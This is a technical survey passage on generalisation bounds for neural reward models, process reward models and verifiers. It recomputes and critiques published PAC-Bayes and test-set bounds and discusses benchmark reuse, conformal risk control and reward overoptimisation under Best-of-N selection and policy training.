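As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a computed generalisation bound, with its prior and KL term stated, for a neural reward model trained on human comparisons or for a process reward model (PRM). One paper prints bound values for PRMs, but they contradict its own theorem. Lamb and colleagues came closest by computing bounds for safety judges, which are verifiers in a broad sense. Zhu and colleagues also published bounds that a reader can largely recompute, but for policies. Most other theorems about reward models contain at least one term that developers cannot calculate.

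### A bound that a reader can recompute

The smallest update that Lamb and colleagues made to Llama Guard 3 8B, one of their judges, takes 80 bits, plus 11 bits to encode its length with the Elias δ code. The KL term is therefore at most 91 × ln 2, or 63 nats. Adding 7 nats for 95% confidence and dividing by Egida's 792 examples gives 0.088 for the right side of the small-kl form. At a training error of 17%, the bound is 0.36, the low end of the range they report for Egida.

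The update is small because all 32 of the model's layers share one 16-bit scale. The usual method of rounding stores a separate scale for each layer, so the update would take 576 bits to describe instead of 80. With the same training error, the bound would then be 0.67.

The reported bound of 1.000 for ordinary LoRA on BeaverTails is harder to recalculate. The paper's shortest description of an ordinary LoRA update on this dataset takes about 0.8 million bits, which gives a bound of about 0.93 at a training error of 14%. The paper may list only the versions with the lowest test error, which can have longer descriptions.

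The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and that the judges did not see them in earlier training. Lamb and colleagues treat all 300,567 BeaverTails examples as independent. If every 20 answers shared a prompt, there would be only about 15,000 independent examples, and the bound for an 80-bit update with a training error of 20% would rise from 0.209 to 0.241. BeaverTails was already public in 2023, before Llama Guard 3 existed, so that judge could have seen the examples.

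### The theorem in VeriBound

Kamoi and colleagues found that a PRM trained on formal proofs also improved at judging ordinary mathematical solutions. Rahman and Alsharari set out to explain this with a bound on the PRM's error on new tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, they state, every posterior Q satisfies

L_test(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + Δ + D + 2D·Lip + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ))/(2m)] + 2R,

where m is the number of labelled steps.

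| Term | Meaning | Can developers calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| L̂(Q) | Training error against the formal labels | Yes |
| Δ | Share of formal labels that are wrong | Only by checking a sample |
| D | Total variation distance between training steps and test steps | Not exactly, but see below |
| Lip | How sharply the PRM's output can change with its input | Only with a stated distance between steps |
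| KL(Q‖P) | Distance of the posterior from the prior | Yes, once both are specified |
| R | Rademacher complexity of the class of PRMs | It is one half if the class can fit any labels |

The Lipschitz and Rademacher terms are unnecessary. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving to a new distribution can raise the expected loss by at most D, so the Lipschitz term only loosens the bound. This argument also assumes that a step has the same correct label in both kinds of task. The KL term already covers every posterior, so the Rademacher term is redundant.

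The theorem cannot explain what Kamoi and colleagues found, because the distance D is too large. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of steps. Nearly all the training steps are written in formal notation and almost no steps of ordinary solutions are, so D is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous, however well the PRM performs.

### The tables in VeriBound

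Rahman and Alsharari report bounds between 1.5 and 2.3 times the measured error on six benchmarks. They do not give a prior, a posterior or a value for the KL term, so readers cannot recompute the bounds. Readers can still compare the reported values with the theorem.

One experiment raises D from 0.05 to 0.30. The third column below shows how much the bound should rise if the Lipschitz term is zero and the other terms stay the same. The last column is 100% minus the reported accuracy on the new tasks.

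| D | Reported bound | Lowest bound consistent with the first row | Error implied by reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.214 |
| 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.218 | 0.228 |
| 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.268 | 0.242 |
| 0.20 | 0.218 | 0.318 | 0.259 |
| 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.368 | 0.277 |
| 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.295 |

In the last two rows, the reported bound is smaller than D alone. Every other term in the theorem is zero or positive, so these numbers cannot be values of the theorem's right side. The reported bound also increases too little with label error, rising by only 0.168 when Δ goes from 0 to 0.20.

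A sensitivity analysis may explain this. It describes a "trade-off weight" on the divergence, with a best value of 0.5, and another weight on the Lipschitz term. A weight below 1 would make the reported bound rise more slowly with D, but neither weight appears in the theorem, and the proof does not cover a weighted formula.

The reported error rates do not agree. The main results give an average accuracy of 78.6% on ProcessBench, or an error of 21.4%. The first row of the divergence experiment gives the same accuracy but an "empirical error" of 0.082. If 0.082 is the training error, the reported bound of 0.168 is below the 21.4% error on new tasks, and the bound is also below the error on new tasks in every other row. If 0.082 is the error on new tasks, it contradicts the accuracy. Both figures could be correct if one were squared error and the other classification error, but the paper defines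 verification error as the rate of wrong classifications.

The claimed tightness varies. The main results imply a bound of 23.7%, which is 1.1 times the error, but in the experiments on label error and divergence, the bound is 1.9 to 2.7 times the error.

Another table reports the gap between the bound and the error when one term of the bound is removed at a time. The gap widens from 2.3 percentage points to between 2.9 and 4.1, although removing a non-negative term from an upper bound should bring it closer to the error or push it below. If the table shows absolute differences, the bound without the label-error term would be 4.1 points below the error, so that term would contribute 6.4 points. But the bound and error in the first row of the divergence experiment match those reported for a label error of 2%.

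Rahman and Alsharari also plot the bound against the number of training examples, m, and report that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The full bound cannot shrink at that rate when Δ and D are positive, because neither depends on m. They promise standard deviations over five random seeds, but the tables contain none.

Because of these contradictions, the tables do not establish a non-vacuous bound for a PRM. The contradictions do not explain how the numbers arose, and they are not evidence that PRMs trained on formal labels generalise badly. The test results of Kamoi and colleagues do not depend on the theorem.

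### A reward model with hidden variables

Liu and colleagues write that VRM, their reward model with hidden variables, can achieve a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model. They argue that an ordinary model has a fixed KL divergence that training cannot reduce, but they do not give its value. The divergence in their formula concerns only hidden variables. An ordinary reward model has none, so its divergence would be zero and the formula would favour the ordinary model. A fair comparison would also need a penalty for fitting both models' weights.

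The VRM paper reports no value for its bound, which cannot fall below 50%. On UltraFeedback-Cleaned, a set of preference pairs, VRM ordered 92.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.0% for the paper's ordinary reward model. This is evidence that VRM is the better model on those pairs, but the theorem does not explain why.

### Linear reward models

Much of the older theory concerns linear reward models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. A frozen language model with one trainable scoring layer is one example. The theory usually assumes that some "true" weights θ\* generated people's preferences, and it bounds the distance between θ\* and the learned weights θ̂ rather than the model's error rate.

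*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a standard result of this kind for d features and n comparisons. The distance is at most

C·√[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here B limits the size of the weights, γ depends on how large score differences can be, and λ is a small number that keeps the distance well defined. The constant C has no stated value, so the formula gives the rate at which the bound improves, but the bound's numerical value can't be calculated.

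*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles to computing earlier bounds. Some bounds depend on the complexity of the class of reward functions, which may be unknown. Some depend on θ\*, which nobody can observe. Others contain a term that does not shrink with more data, such as λB². The last objection is weak for linear models, because the analyst can reduce λ as n grows. It is stronger for non-linear models, where that term also depends on the curvature of the reward function.

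Chen and colleagues remove θ\* by expanding the loss around θ̂ instead. Their bound depends on a matrix that records which changes to the weights affect the score differences in the training pairs. If some change affects none of these differences, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound does not apply.

For a large neural reward model, that eigenvalue is always zero. The running example has far fewer pairs than weights, and more data would not make the eigenvalue nonzero, because some changes to a transformer's weights leave every output the same.

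The bound is loose even for small linear models. Its formula implies that the limit on the typical error in a score difference cannot be lower than

2d·√(8 ln(2d/δ)/n).

With 84 weights, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on the score error is 13.5. A score difference of 3 corresponds to a 95% preference, so an error of 13.5 leaves the preferences almost entirely undetermined.

The theory was more useful for choosing data. Chen and colleagues trained an 84-weight reward model for a simulated running robot on 100 comparisons and got 73.4% accuracy. Adding 50 randomly chosen examples raised accuracy to 77.4%, while instead adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. They do not report a value for the bound.

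Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) also assume a linear reward in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, but they bound the policy's performance. They assume that the true reward is available during training, so their result does not cover errors in a learned reward model. They argue from algorithmic stability: if replacing one training prompt hardly changes the trained policy's results on any prompt, the policy cannot have overfitted much.

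One published bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the paper describes it as independent of the number of features. But its constant contains the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a feature matrix, which generally falls as the training data cover more features. The constant also takes the worst case over all possible datasets, so developers cannot calculate it from their own dataset.

Another of their theorems does have explicit constants, and gives a number of prompts that is enough to identify the true weights exactly. If the feature vectors and true weights have length at most 1, that number is more than 24 million for 24 features.

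### Convergence rates for neural reward models

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of linearity. It bounds regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the learned model scores highest. The bound improves when people's preferences are clear, meaning that few prompts have a best answer that wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

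In the most favourable case, the bound's main term shrinks as N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the input dimension and β measures the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 4,096 and β = 1, the exponent is −1/4,098, so going from one comparison to 100,000 would reduce the term by only 0.3%. Real preferences may depend on far fewer dimensions, but the theorem's rate still depends on the full input dimension. The theorem's constants are also unspecified.

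*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives another finite-sample bound for neural preference scores. It separates error caused by limited data from error caused by the network's limited capacity, and adds a "triangle-curl" term for the structure of the preferences. The capacity term depends on the true preferences, so developers cannot compute it from their training data. Tang and colleagues' bound for policies has a similar problem, because it includes the reward model's error against the true reward.

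| Work | Quantity bounded | Main obstacle to recomputing it | Value reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | A safety judge's error rate and Brier score | None in principle | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | A policy's accuracy | None in principle | Yes |
| Rahman and Alsharari | A PRM's error on new tasks | No prior, posterior or KL value | Yes, but inconsistent with the theorem |
| Song and colleagues | A PRM's absolute error | Unspecified constant | No |
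| Liu and colleagues | Misordered pairs | No penalty for fitting the weights | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance from the true weights | Smallest eigenvalue is zero for large networks | No |
| Li and colleagues | A policy's performance | Worst case over all datasets | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Regret | Unspecified constants | No |

### A checklist for a reproducible bound

Developers who publish a bound should give enough detail for a reader to rebuild the model and repeat the calculation. The right-hand column shows what they might report for the running example, using an invented update of 3,426 bits.

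| Detail to publish | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| The exact model | A named pretrained checkpoint plus a 3,426-bit update, with the decoder |
| The loss and its trivial value | Ranking error, with ties as errors; 0.5 for a coin toss |
| The independent unit and its number | 100,000 prompts, with one pair each |
| The prior, and evidence that it came first | A prior based on file length; decoder and checkpoint released before labelling began |
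| The KL term | 3,426 × ln 2 + 2 ln 3,426 = 2,391 nats |
| The training error of the rebuilt model | 5%, measured on all 100,000 pairs |
| Choices made after seeing the labels | None; choosing among 16 decoders would add 4 bits |
| The inequality and confidence level | Small-kl form, δ = 0.05 |
| Allowances for wrong labels or new tasks | None; the bound covers new pairs with labels from the same process |
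| The resulting bound | 11.2% |

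## Bounds compared with held-out error

Developers can also measure a reward model's error by labelling fresh examples and counting the model's mistakes. A short proof is enough to convert that count into a guaranteed bound on the model's error, usually much tighter than any bound they could compute from the training data.

### The test-set bound

Suppose developers finish a model and then draw m fresh examples. The model's losses on them are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the population error as their expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the held-out error falls short of the population error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

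population error ≤ held-out error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The argument concerns a single model that the fresh examples did not influence, so it needs no union bound or KL term and does not depend on the number of weights.

For losses of 0 or 1, developers can get a tighter bound by using the binomial distribution directly. If the model makes k mistakes, the bound is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer mistakes would still occur with probability at least δ. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this version tight among test-set bounds for such losses. They also describe the Chernoff version, the inequality used earlier for a verifier tested on fresh steps. It is looser, but it also covers losses between 0 and 1, such as absolute error.

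The table compares the three for 2,000 fresh pairs and δ = 0.05.

| Mistakes in 2,000 pairs | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 100 (5%) | 7.7% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 320 (16%) | 18.7% | 18.1% | 17.4% |

### Splitting 10,000 pairs

A fair comparison has to give both methods the same labels. Suppose developers have 10,000 labelled pairs. If they hold out 2,000, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.027. A PAC-Bayes bound on all 10,000 has the same penalty in its square-root form only if

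KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ≤ 2 × 10,000 × 0.0274² ≈ 15.0 nats.

The logarithmic term takes 8.3 nats, which leaves 6.7 for the KL term, enough to choose among about 800 models fixed in advance. The smallest update by Lamb and colleagues takes 80 bits plus the bits that encode its length, so its KL term is 63 nats. With a training error of 5% on 10,000 pairs, it would give a small-kl bound of 8.0%.

Collecting more labels does not make the PAC-Bayes bound as tight as the held-out bound. With 100,000 pairs and 20,000 held out, both penalties shrink, but the KL term would have to be below 5.5 nats for the PAC-Bayes penalty to be the smaller of the two.

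This comparison ignores the accuracy lost by holding pairs out of training. Suppose a model trained on all 10,000 pairs has an error of 5%. Training on only 8,000 would raise the error to 5.6% if error falls in proportion to 1/√n, or to 6.25% if it falls in proportion to 1/n. The increase would be smaller if some of the error comes from disagreement among labellers, because more data cannot remove that part. The next table shows how large the KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound could be in each case, using the small-kl form and assuming a training error of 5%.

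| Error after training on 8,000 pairs | Exact bound from 2,000 held-out pairs | Largest KL term that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | None |
| 5.6% | 6.5% | 12 nats |
| 6.25% | 7.2% | 32 nats |
| 10% | 11.2% | 228 nats |

In the first row, the bound is very slightly higher than the one from the held-out test, even with a KL term of zero. An update of about 330 bits would give a competitive bound only if training on a fifth less data doubled the model's error.

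If developers retrain on all 10,000 pairs after the test, the new model will probably be a little better, but the guarantee covers only the model they tested.

### Zhu and colleagues' unused prompts

Zhu and colleagues' mathematics bound has a penalty of 0.109, mostly due to the length of the compressed update. A test on 4,096 fresh prompts would have a penalty of 0.019.

They did not need to collect new prompts for such a test. According to their appendix, the teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the final pipeline used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts, or 5.6%. A test on the other 430,000 would have a penalty of about 0.002. They tried three learning rates. Even if every run in both stages had used different prompts, about 379,000 would remain, and the penalty would still round to 0.002.

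Such a test need not require more computation. Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts, 262,144 in total. Sampling one answer to each of 262,144 unused prompts would have taken about as much computation and given a penalty of 0.0024.

Their actual evaluation was already close to a held-out test, because they drew the 4,096 prompts at random from the whole dataset and, on average, no more than about 230 of them had played any part in training. Dropping those would leave a test set with a penalty of 0.020.

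Much of the published bound's tightness also comes from the unused prompts. The theorem validly counts all 456,285 prompts as training data, which gives a penalty of 0.077 for fitting them. If the dataset had contained only the 25,600 prompts that training could have used, the penalty for the same update would have been 0.324.

A held-out test on this dataset would still underestimate the error if the base model was pretrained on the problems, or if the unused prompts include near-copies of the training prompts.

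### What training-set bounds can do

A training-set bound is most attractive when labels are so scarce that holding any out makes the model much worse. Foong and colleagues studied this case with artificial classification problems of 30 examples each. To make each method's guarantees as tight as possible, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to choose the prior, the posterior and the form of the bound. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was tighter still, but the classifiers chosen for it at that split had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes ones.

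When the posterior equals the prior, this family of PAC-Bayes bounds provably cannot match the exact binomial bound. At best, it reduces to the Chernoff bound, so closing the gap would require a different proof technique.

Reward modelling rarely involves as few as 30 labels. Lamb and colleagues had 792 training examples from Egida, and their best bound was 36.0%. If they had held out 158 of these and the judge had misjudged 27 (17%), the exact bound would have been 23%. The held-out bound would have been as weak as the published one only if training on the remaining 634 examples had raised the error to almost 30%.

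PAC-Bayes bounds also let developers choose among many models, but so does a held-out test, by the ln M rule, if they list the candidates in advance. The rule does not apply when the set of candidates is infinite, such as when developers use the held-out labels to tune the weights for combining 50 reward models. A PAC-Bayes bound still applies if they round the weights, but with 2,000 held-out pairs, an error of 5% and 50 eight-bit weights, the bound would be about 25%.

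Developers can also train directly on a bound, whereas held-out data stops being held out once training uses it. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) does this for rules that assign medical treatments. The recorded outcome may overstate the real benefit, so the method subtracts an assumed limit on the overstatement and maximises a lower bound on the rule's true value. It doesn't require splitting the data, but the result depends on the assumed limit being correct, which the recorded outcomes alone cannot establish.

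Finally, unlike a held-out error, a training-set bound can help explain why a model generalises. A low training error and a short description together give a reason for the model's success, because an update of 3,426 bits is too small to store 100,000 coin-toss labels. This explanation does not extend to Zhu and colleagues' larger and more accurate teachers.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Developers can shrink the KL term by learning the prior from part of the data, but then only the remaining examples count in the bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls this a "leaky" pipeline. The bound has no term for the number of examples used to learn the prior, whether 50 or 50,000.

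*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fixes the leak by reusing data across the stages described earlier. With T parts of data, the posterior from stage t learns from parts 1 to t, and the bound evaluates it on parts t to T, so each part after the first helps test earlier posteriors as well as train new ones. At each stage, the method bounds the excess loss (the new posterior's error minus κ times the old one's) and adds κ times the previous bound. The paper sets κ to one half, so the excess loss on a single example is 0 if both models are right, ½ if both are wrong, 1 if only the new model is wrong and −½ if only the old one is. The ordinary small-kl form cannot exploit the low variance when the models mostly agree, so the paper extends the split-kl bound to losses with more than three values.

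The test used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, split into eight parts that increased in size from 469 images to 30,000. The bound fell from 0.612 after the first stage to 0.166 after the seventh. At the last stage, the bound on the excess loss was 0.074, and adding half of 0.166 gave a final bound of 0.158. The test error was 0.097. An ordinary learned prior gave a bound of 0.408, and the best earlier method gave 0.192. On a harder dataset of clothing images, the final bound was 0.242 and the test error was 0.192.

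Wu and colleagues did not compare their bound with a plain test-set bound, but their results are enough to estimate one. The seventh posterior was trained on only the first 30,000 images and had a test error of 0.099. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the other 30,000, the exact binomial bound would be 0.102. The last stage lowered the test error by 0.002, but the recursive bound for the final posterior was 0.056 higher than this binomial bound for the seventh.

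García-Pérez and colleagues object that a learned prior turns the bound into a test of the prior, and this applies to the last stage. Foong and colleagues show that if the posterior equals the prior, the small-kl form is exactly the Chernoff bound with an extra ln(2√n)/n. The last stage is close to this case, with a KL term of only about 18 nats. In the early stages, however, the bound covered real learning. The second stage, for example, had a KL term of roughly 1,800 nats and cut the test error from 0.532 to 0.215.

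Tasdighi and colleagues applied the recursion to simulated walking robots. They trained a control policy, froze it and recorded 100 episodes. They divided these into six parts of 3 to 50 episodes and trained a second network to predict the policy's returns. For a humanoid robot, the six-stage bounds were about as tight as non-recursive ones computed from twice as much data. The bounds limit the second network's prediction error, not how often the robot falls. Successive states in an episode are also dependent. The researchers kept only every third or fifth state, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

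Because the policy was frozen, a test-set bound could have covered its performance directly, without a second network. With 100 independent episodes, a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the policy's average return would have a margin of 12% of the range of possible returns.

### Benchmark reuse

A test-set bound assumes that the test examples had no influence on the model. Developers violate this assumption when they check a model's score on a public benchmark, change the model and check again. The ln M rule covers only candidates fixed beforehand, and adaptive use can bias the measured error by far more than the rule allows for.

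RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, has 2,985 pairs. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to it. The best set will score about 53%. If the developer reverses all the answers in every set that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, the vote will score about 68% on the benchmark. On new pairs, the vote would be right only half the time.

Ordinary trial and error can lead reward-model developers to overfit to a benchmark unintentionally, though less than deliberate effort would. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when the models were used to train policies. One possible reason is overfitting to the benchmark, and another is that RewardBench measures something other than what policy training needs.

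*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased human queries. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, but much of that drop may come from the format. On the original, the model has to rank one good answer above one bad answer, while on most of the new benchmark it has to rank one good answer above three bad ones. If the comparisons were independent, a model that gets 90% of single comparisons right would get all three right 73% of the time, a fall of 17 points without any overfitting. The new questions are also harder, and some test new skills.

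A comparison between groups of models gives better evidence of overfitting. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without tuning them to the new benchmark. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for models from other developers. Malik and colleagues take this to indicate "a potential of metric capture to version 1". However, the other developers' models also differ from one another in more ways, which could explain the weaker agreement.

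Small subsets add ordinary sampling error. The new benchmark has 160 prompts on following precise instructions, and the highest-ranked model overall scored 66.3% on them. The Hoeffding penalty, allowing for a choice among 100 models, is 15 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 51%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for language-model judges, uses 100 cases from each of five subsets for development and tests on the rest. This split is sound, but it leaves only 60 test cases on precise instructions, where the penalty is 16 points even for a single judge. Its scores also aren't comparable with those of a judge developed without the benchmark's questions.

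Dataset reuse is also a problem for training-set bounds. If developers choose a compression method because earlier papers reported good results with it on the same public dataset, the data have influenced the prior, and the KL term does not account for those earlier experiments. The most reliable remedy for either kind of bound is to collect new labels, and a test-set bound needs only a few thousand.

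### Conformal risk control

Developers often want to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit, rather than measure the error at a threshold they have already chosen. Conformal risk control does this with held-out labels. Suppose a verifier accepts answers that score above a threshold, and the loss is 1 when it accepts an incorrect answer. Raising the threshold can only lower this loss. With n labelled examples, the developers pick the lowest threshold at which

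(incorrect answers accepted + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the target.

With an error target of 5% and 2,000 labelled examples, the verifier may accept at most 99 incorrect answers. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples, so one unlucky set could lead to a higher error. To be 95% confident in the particular threshold they choose, developers could allow only 83 incorrect answers under the exact binomial bound. If they test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first one that fails, they don't need to correct for testing several.

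Like any test-set bound, this one does not depend on model size. Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Acting* that conformal risk control and similar methods require exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally likely. A model that keeps learning after deployment breaks this condition. Their example is a hospital that updates its question-answering model weekly and can tolerate failures in at most 5% of the answers it releases, as judged by an automatic verifier.

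The method keeps a running score of the evidence that each candidate threshold is safe. The score rises when an answer passes the verifier and falls when one fails. If a threshold is unsafe throughout, its score is unlikely ever to become large, however long the hospital watches, so a large score certifies the threshold as safe. The hospital then uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases no answers if none is certified.

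This flexibility requires many observations. With 15 thresholds, a 5% limit and δ = 0.05, the formulas can certify the first threshold only after about 2,240 answers without a failure. An exact binomial test of one threshold for an unchanging model needs only 59. Both guarantees cover only failures that the verifier detects, so the hospital would need a separate test against human labels to learn how many the verifier misses.

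## When the model is used to select or train

A bound on a reward model's average error applies to outputs drawn in the same way as the training data. Developers then use the model to find high-scoring outputs, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. The model's error on the selected outputs can therefore be far higher than its average error.

### From one output to the best of N

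Suppose a fraction ε of all of a policy's outputs are incorrect but the verifier accepts them. In Best-of-N, the policy writes N outputs and the developers keep the one with the highest score. By the union bound, the chance that the N outputs include a false acceptance is at most Nε. If the outputs are independent and ε is the same for every prompt, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. The table uses ε = 0.01.

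| N | Nε | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.149 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.474 |
| 256 | 2.56 (vacuous) | 0.924 |

With ε = 0.1, the bound is vacuous from N = 10, when the exact chance is 65%.

Mistakes that cluster on a few prompts do less damage. If the verifier accepts only wrong outputs on 1% of prompts and makes no mistakes on the rest, the chance stays at 1% however large N is. A bound on the average error does not distinguish this verifier from the one in the table.

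The developers may also end up with a wrong output that the verifier accepts, even if they don't select for one. Suppose the verifier only answers yes or no, and they take the first output it accepts. The probability that this output is wrong is ε/(ε + a), where ε is the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted and a is the share that are correct and accepted. With ε = 0.01 and a = 0.5, this is about 2%. On a hard problem with the same ε and a = 0.01, it is 50%. Drawing more outputs does not change these probabilities.

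Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit the accuracy of resampling, however much compute is used. On two programming benchmarks, a model's single-attempt accuracy was strongly correlated with its false positive rate, so no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. Once they counted the harm from wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accordingly measures a verifier's errors before deciding how much to rely on it.

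A model that ranks outputs can do worse than one that answers yes or no. Suppose the example reward model gives its highest scores to 2.6% of answers, all of them bad, and makes no other mistakes. About 5% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the ranking error is still 5%. But best-of-64 would return one of these bad answers 81% of the time.

### An accuracy theorem for process reward models

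Song and colleagues try to carry their PAC-Bayes bound through to the accuracy of the selected answer. For a single question, γ is the gap in true reward between the best and second-best of N sampled solutions, and p_N is the probability that at least one of the solutions is good enough to give the right answer. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution's score is within ε of its true reward. They also assume that the errors are independent and average zero. Their theorem states that

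P(correct answer) ≥ p_N·[1 − δ − (N − 1)·exp(−γ²/(8ε²))].

With γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the exponential is 0.011. If δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.78 at N = 16, falls below zero at N = 87 and reaches −1.88 at N = 256.

The ε in this theorem has to limit the error on every candidate. Song and colleagues take ε from their PAC-Bayes bound, which limits only the average generalisation gap and leaves out the training error. Markov's inequality can turn a limit on the average error into one that holds for all N candidates with high probability, but the average then has to be very small. To be 95% sure that none of 16 scores is off by 0.15 or more, half the 0.3 gap, developers would need an average absolute error below 0.15 × 0.05/16, or about 0.0005. Even with no training error and a KL term of only 2,000 nats, the small-kl form of the bound would need about 4.3 million independent examples to guarantee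 an average that low.

The exponential term is also of little use when the assumption holds. If every score is within 0.05 of the truth and the gap is 0.3, the best solution outscores every other by at least 0.2, so the verifier picks it for any N. The same argument works whenever γ exceeds 2ε. When γ is 2ε or less, the exponential is at least 0.61, so the bound is vacuous for N ≥ 3.

The gap causes a further problem. Two equally good correct solutions make γ zero and the bound vacuous, although either solution would do.

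The penalty in Song and colleagues' formula grows with N, so a less accurate reward model calls for fewer samples, although they conclude that it calls for more. To guarantee 80% accuracy with γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, N can be at most 14 when ε = 0.05, and at most 4 when ε = 0.06.

### Low error and low regret

Regret is the true reward that developers lose by using the selected outputs instead of those of a better policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how large regret can be when the reward model has a small mean squared error (MSE) on the original policy's outputs.

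As in the argument for Nε, Best-of-N is at most N times as likely to select any given output as the model is to produce it in a single draw. The average squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most N × MSE, and the typical error is at most √(N × MSE). With rewards between 0 and 1 and an MSE of 0.0025, the typical error on ordinary outputs is 0.05. On selected outputs, the bound is 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.4 at N = 64, and it becomes vacuous at N = 400.

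Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of Best-of-N is at most of the order of

C·ln(1/√MSE)/N + √(N × MSE),

for rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N. C measures how rare the better policy's outputs are under the original one. If the better policy writes only the best 1% of the original's outputs, C is 100. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output. The second rises because the sample also contains more outputs that the reward model overrates. They also construct problems in which regret really does grow like √(N × MSE), apart from logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

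No other selection method avoids the difficulty entirely. For any method, and any C of at least 16 that the policy allows, some true reward and some reward model with the given MSE produce a regret of at least ¼√(C × MSE). A model with an MSE of 0.0025 can be wrong by a full point on 0.25% of outputs. If those are the outputs that matter, C is 400 and the regret is at least 0.25.

These are worst cases for a fixed prompt, and a particular reward model may do much better. They show that a low average error does not by itself guarantee low regret. Best-of-N showed the predicted pattern on GSM8K, where accuracy rose with N and then fell while the selected answers' scores kept rising.

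MSE is an awkward measure for models trained on comparisons, because multiplying all the scores by ten changes it without changing which output wins. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure pairwise error on two outputs from the same policy, and judge the result by its win rate against that policy. They prove that Best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate when N is properly tuned, but too large an N still does harm. A low pairwise error also does not ensure low regret in true reward, because it counts every misordered pair equally, however large the difference in quality.

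### Training a policy on the scores

Training changes the policy so that it produces more outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a stronger "gold-standard" reward rose at first and then fell.

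Tang and colleagues bound the effect of this movement on the reward model's error. Under the trained policy, the difference between the average learned reward and the average true reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) × √MSE,

where the MSE is measured on the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average, over that distribution, of the squared ratio between an example's new probability and its old one. The proof writes the error under the new policy as a weighted average over the old data and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

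Suppose a policy learns to write exactly what Best-of-64 would have selected, on the same prompts. If no two scores are equal, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), or about 32 for N = 64. With an MSE of 0.0025, the bound is √32 × √0.0025, or about 0.28. If the reward model gives the new policy's outputs an average of 0.80, their true average is at least about 0.52.

Developers can observe only some of what the formula requires.

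| Quantity | Can developers observe it? |
|---|---|
| MSE | Not from pairwise preferences; it can be estimated if a checker supplies the true reward |
| Shift in outputs | Partly; both policies give a probability for any output, but rare outputs can dominate the average |
| Shift in prompts | Rarely, because it needs the probability of each prompt in both datasets |

Tang and colleagues separate the two shifts by bounding √(1 + χ²) by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for outputs. The factor for outputs is the worst case over all prompts, which we cannot determine from a sample of prompts. The bound is infinite if the trained policy can produce an output that the old policy could not. This can easily happen if developers collected the preference data with a sampler that excludes unlikely tokens.

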